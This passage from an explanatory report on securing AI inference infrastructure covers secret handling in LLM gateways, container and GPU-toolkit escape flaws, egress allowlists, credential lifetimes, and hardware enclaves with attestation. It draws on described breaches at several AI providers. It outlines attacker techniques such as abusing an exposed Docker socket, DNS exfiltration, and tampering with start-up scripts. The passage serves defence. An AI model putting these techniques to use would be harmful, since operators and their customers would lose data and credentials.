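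Restricted rights would not have protected the provider keys, because the gateway needs them to work. Microsoft recommends moving keys from environment variables to a managed secret store, a service that supplies them on request. This helps because the store can log each request and replace a stolen key quickly, but an attacker running as the gateway can still request the keys.

Keeping the provider's key in a separate process offers more protection. The gateway can pass each request to a small program that adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. The gateway never holds the key, so an attacker who breaks into it can spend the company's money during the break-in but cannot steal the key. The small program needs careful review because it holds all the credentials, but it has far less code than the gateway and handles simpler input. The extra step adds only milliseconds to a model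 response that takes seconds.

The LiteLLM attackers could copy the tables of keys because the gateway's database account could read them. Microsoft advises giving that account access only to the tables it needs, but the gateway probably needed those tables.

### Containers and the GPU exception

A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network connections. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over a program in a well-configured container can read that program's data but should not be able to see other containers or the host's files.

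In the Kestra break-in, the container offered almost no protection because of one setting. Docker, a common program for running containers, accepts commands through a socket, and the operator had made that socket available inside Kestra's container, presumably so that Kestra could start tasks in containers of their own. The attackers used it to read the settings of other containers, including any passwords stored there. Anyone who can send commands to Docker can usually also start a container with access to the host's files.

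A read-only file system would have made the RAGFlow attack harder. The attackers had to change the program's start-up files to keep intercepting keys after a restart. If those files had been read-only, the attackers could have altered only the running program, and a restart would have removed the change. With a read-only file system, operators have to install updates by replacing the whole container, which many do anyway.

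A container is normally isolated from the host's devices, so using a GPU requires an exception. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes this exception by connecting the GPU and its driver files when a container starts. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with full administrative rights and handles information from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. If a stranger built the image, that information crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the toolkit.

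Wiz found two serious flaws at this boundary:

- CVE-2024-0132 was a timing error. The toolkit checked a file location and used it later, and a malicious image could change what the location referred to in between. This could expose the host's entire file system to the container. Version 1.16.2 fixed the flaw in September 2024, but the fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA closed a remaining route in version 1.17.4.
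- CVE-2025-23266 let an image influence the settings of a helper program that the toolkit ran as administrator, and so run code on the host. Version 1.17.8 fixed it in July 2025.

Both were researchers' demonstrations. The flaws matter most to cloud companies that run customers' images on shared machines, because a customer could escape from their own container and reach other customers' models and data. The flaws take effect when a container starts, so an attacker who hijacks a running inference server would first need a way to start a container from a malicious image. The Docker socket in the Kestra case could have provided one.

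Wiz argues that containers should not be the only barrier between customers, and the two flaws support this. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it still has to get through the software that separates virtual machines. The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because the operator has to assign each virtual machine a GPU or a fixed part of one, and some of that capacity will sit idle when the customer isn't using it. The extra isolation seems worthwhile between customers who do not trust each other, but a company that runs only its own models gains less from it.

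### Outgoing connections and short-lived credentials

Operators often restrict incoming connections but leave outgoing ones open, which makes it easy for attackers to send out stolen data. In the LiteLLM break-in, the attackers' code tried three programs in turn to send out the keys it had collected. A firewall that allowed outgoing connections only to the company's model providers would have blocked all three attempts, as well as the download of the mining software.

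This kind of allowlist has gaps. Attackers can hide small amounts of data in domain name lookups, which many firewalls let through, and Microsoft saw such lookups in the LiteLLM case. The Kestra attackers stored part of what they collected in Kestra's own database, so they did not need a new outgoing connection for that part. They could presumably read it back through the web interface they had used to get in.

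Network limits also help when no attacker's code is running. Blocking MLflow's access to the cloud's credential service would have stopped attackers from using MLflow to steal credentials from it. However, someone has to update the list of allowed addresses whenever a provider changes its addresses. Features that fetch pictures from arbitrary websites will not work unless the operator sends those downloads through a separate machine.

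Credentials that expire limit the damage after a theft. LiteLLM's exposed key still worked about five months later. If it had expired after a day, the October attackers would have needed another way in. Credentials have to expire quickly, though, because attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious package. A 12-hour credential stolen at a random moment has six hours left on average, which is often enough for such an attacker. A one-hour credential would have expired before that first known test. An attacker who remains on the machine can collect new credentials as the system issues them, so short lifetimes help only once the operator has removed the attacker.

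The access a credential grants matters as much as how long it lasts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group stole secrets and billing information from Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the effects on three of its customers. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for it, and Uber's alerts did not go off. A key from the coding company Cursor gave access to stored records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace cache. Notion found that the exposed data included chat transcripts.

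David recommends limiting each supplier's key to the data the supplier needs and the network addresses it should connect from. An address limit would have been especially useful at Uber, where the credentials were genuine and checking the password alone could not have revealed the theft. The limit helps less if the attacker works from inside the supplier's own network.

### Hardware enclaves and attestation

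With all these measures, the customer must still trust the operator, whose administrators can normally read a server's memory. A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is designed to remove that need. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and decrypts it only for the program inside, so the host's operating system and administrators see scrambled data. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can also be part of an enclave.

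Encryption alone does not tell a customer which program is inside. Attestation provides that evidence:

1. While the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a measurement m of its software. For each component c it replaces m with H(m ‖ H(c)), where H is a cryptographic hash and ‖ means joining two values. A change to any component changes the final measurement.
2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
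3. The customer's device sends a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and the enclave's public key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
5. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published software.
6. If they match, the device encrypts the request with the enclave's public key and sends it.

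Only software inside the enclave can decrypt the request. An administrator who copies the server's memory gets nothing readable, and one who swaps in a modified version of SGLang changes the enclave's measurement.

At NEAR AI, the attacker's code ran inside the enclave. SGLang has to process requests in readable form, so a flaw in it let the attacker read them too. The processor did not block this access because it could not distinguish it from the authorised program reading its own memory. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

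Attestation would not have warned customers either. The hardware measures the software when it starts, and an attacker who takes over a running process does not change that measurement. A hash check on a model file has the same weakness. Measuring the server again would help only if the attacker had altered the files or code being measured. Even a perfect measurement shows only which program is running, not whether it has flaws. A customer who checked NEAR AI's server on November 8 could have received valid confirmation that it was running the published, vulnerable version.

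The management software around an enclave can also be a weak point. Phala rents out confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that hold a whole operating system. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an attack between May 31 and June 1, 2026, that used a bug in the company's web interface to change other customers' machines. The attacker replaced the script that runs before each machine's main program with one that copied the machine's secrets to an outside server. Saving the change restarted the machine and ran the new script. Phala found that the attack did not affect the hardware protection, attestation, or machines whose keys were managed through a blockchain. Those machines were probably safe because their owners must approve a changed configuration before it can receive any keys. Phala has fixed the bug.

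Enclaves still protect against a dishonest administrator or a criminal who has taken over the host, either of whom can read everything on an ordinary server. The 18 agents at NEAR AI ran outside the enclave. If the attacker reached them through the host, an enclave might have kept their chat histories private, but NEAR AI has not said how the attacker got in.

Designers have to keep the decryption keys away from an inference server to limit what it can read if it is hijacked. GIFT does this with a separate monitor, but it is still a research system. A simpler option is to run each customer's requests in a separate enclave, so that a flaw exposes only one customer's data. This design loses most of the savings from batching. It might suit a hospital or a bank that can keep a GPU busy by itself, but it would be very expensive for a public chatbot.

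The hardware encryption itself reduces throughput less. At the 6.7% throughput loss measured for GIFT's confidential version, an operator with 100 GPUs would need about seven more to serve the same traffic. The extra GPUs are worthwhile if customers have reason to distrust the host. An operator mainly worried about outsiders would do better to start by removing the paths from inference servers to customer databases. This requires no extra GPUs, and it would have kept the attacker at NEAR AI away from the account details if the attacker reached them through the network.
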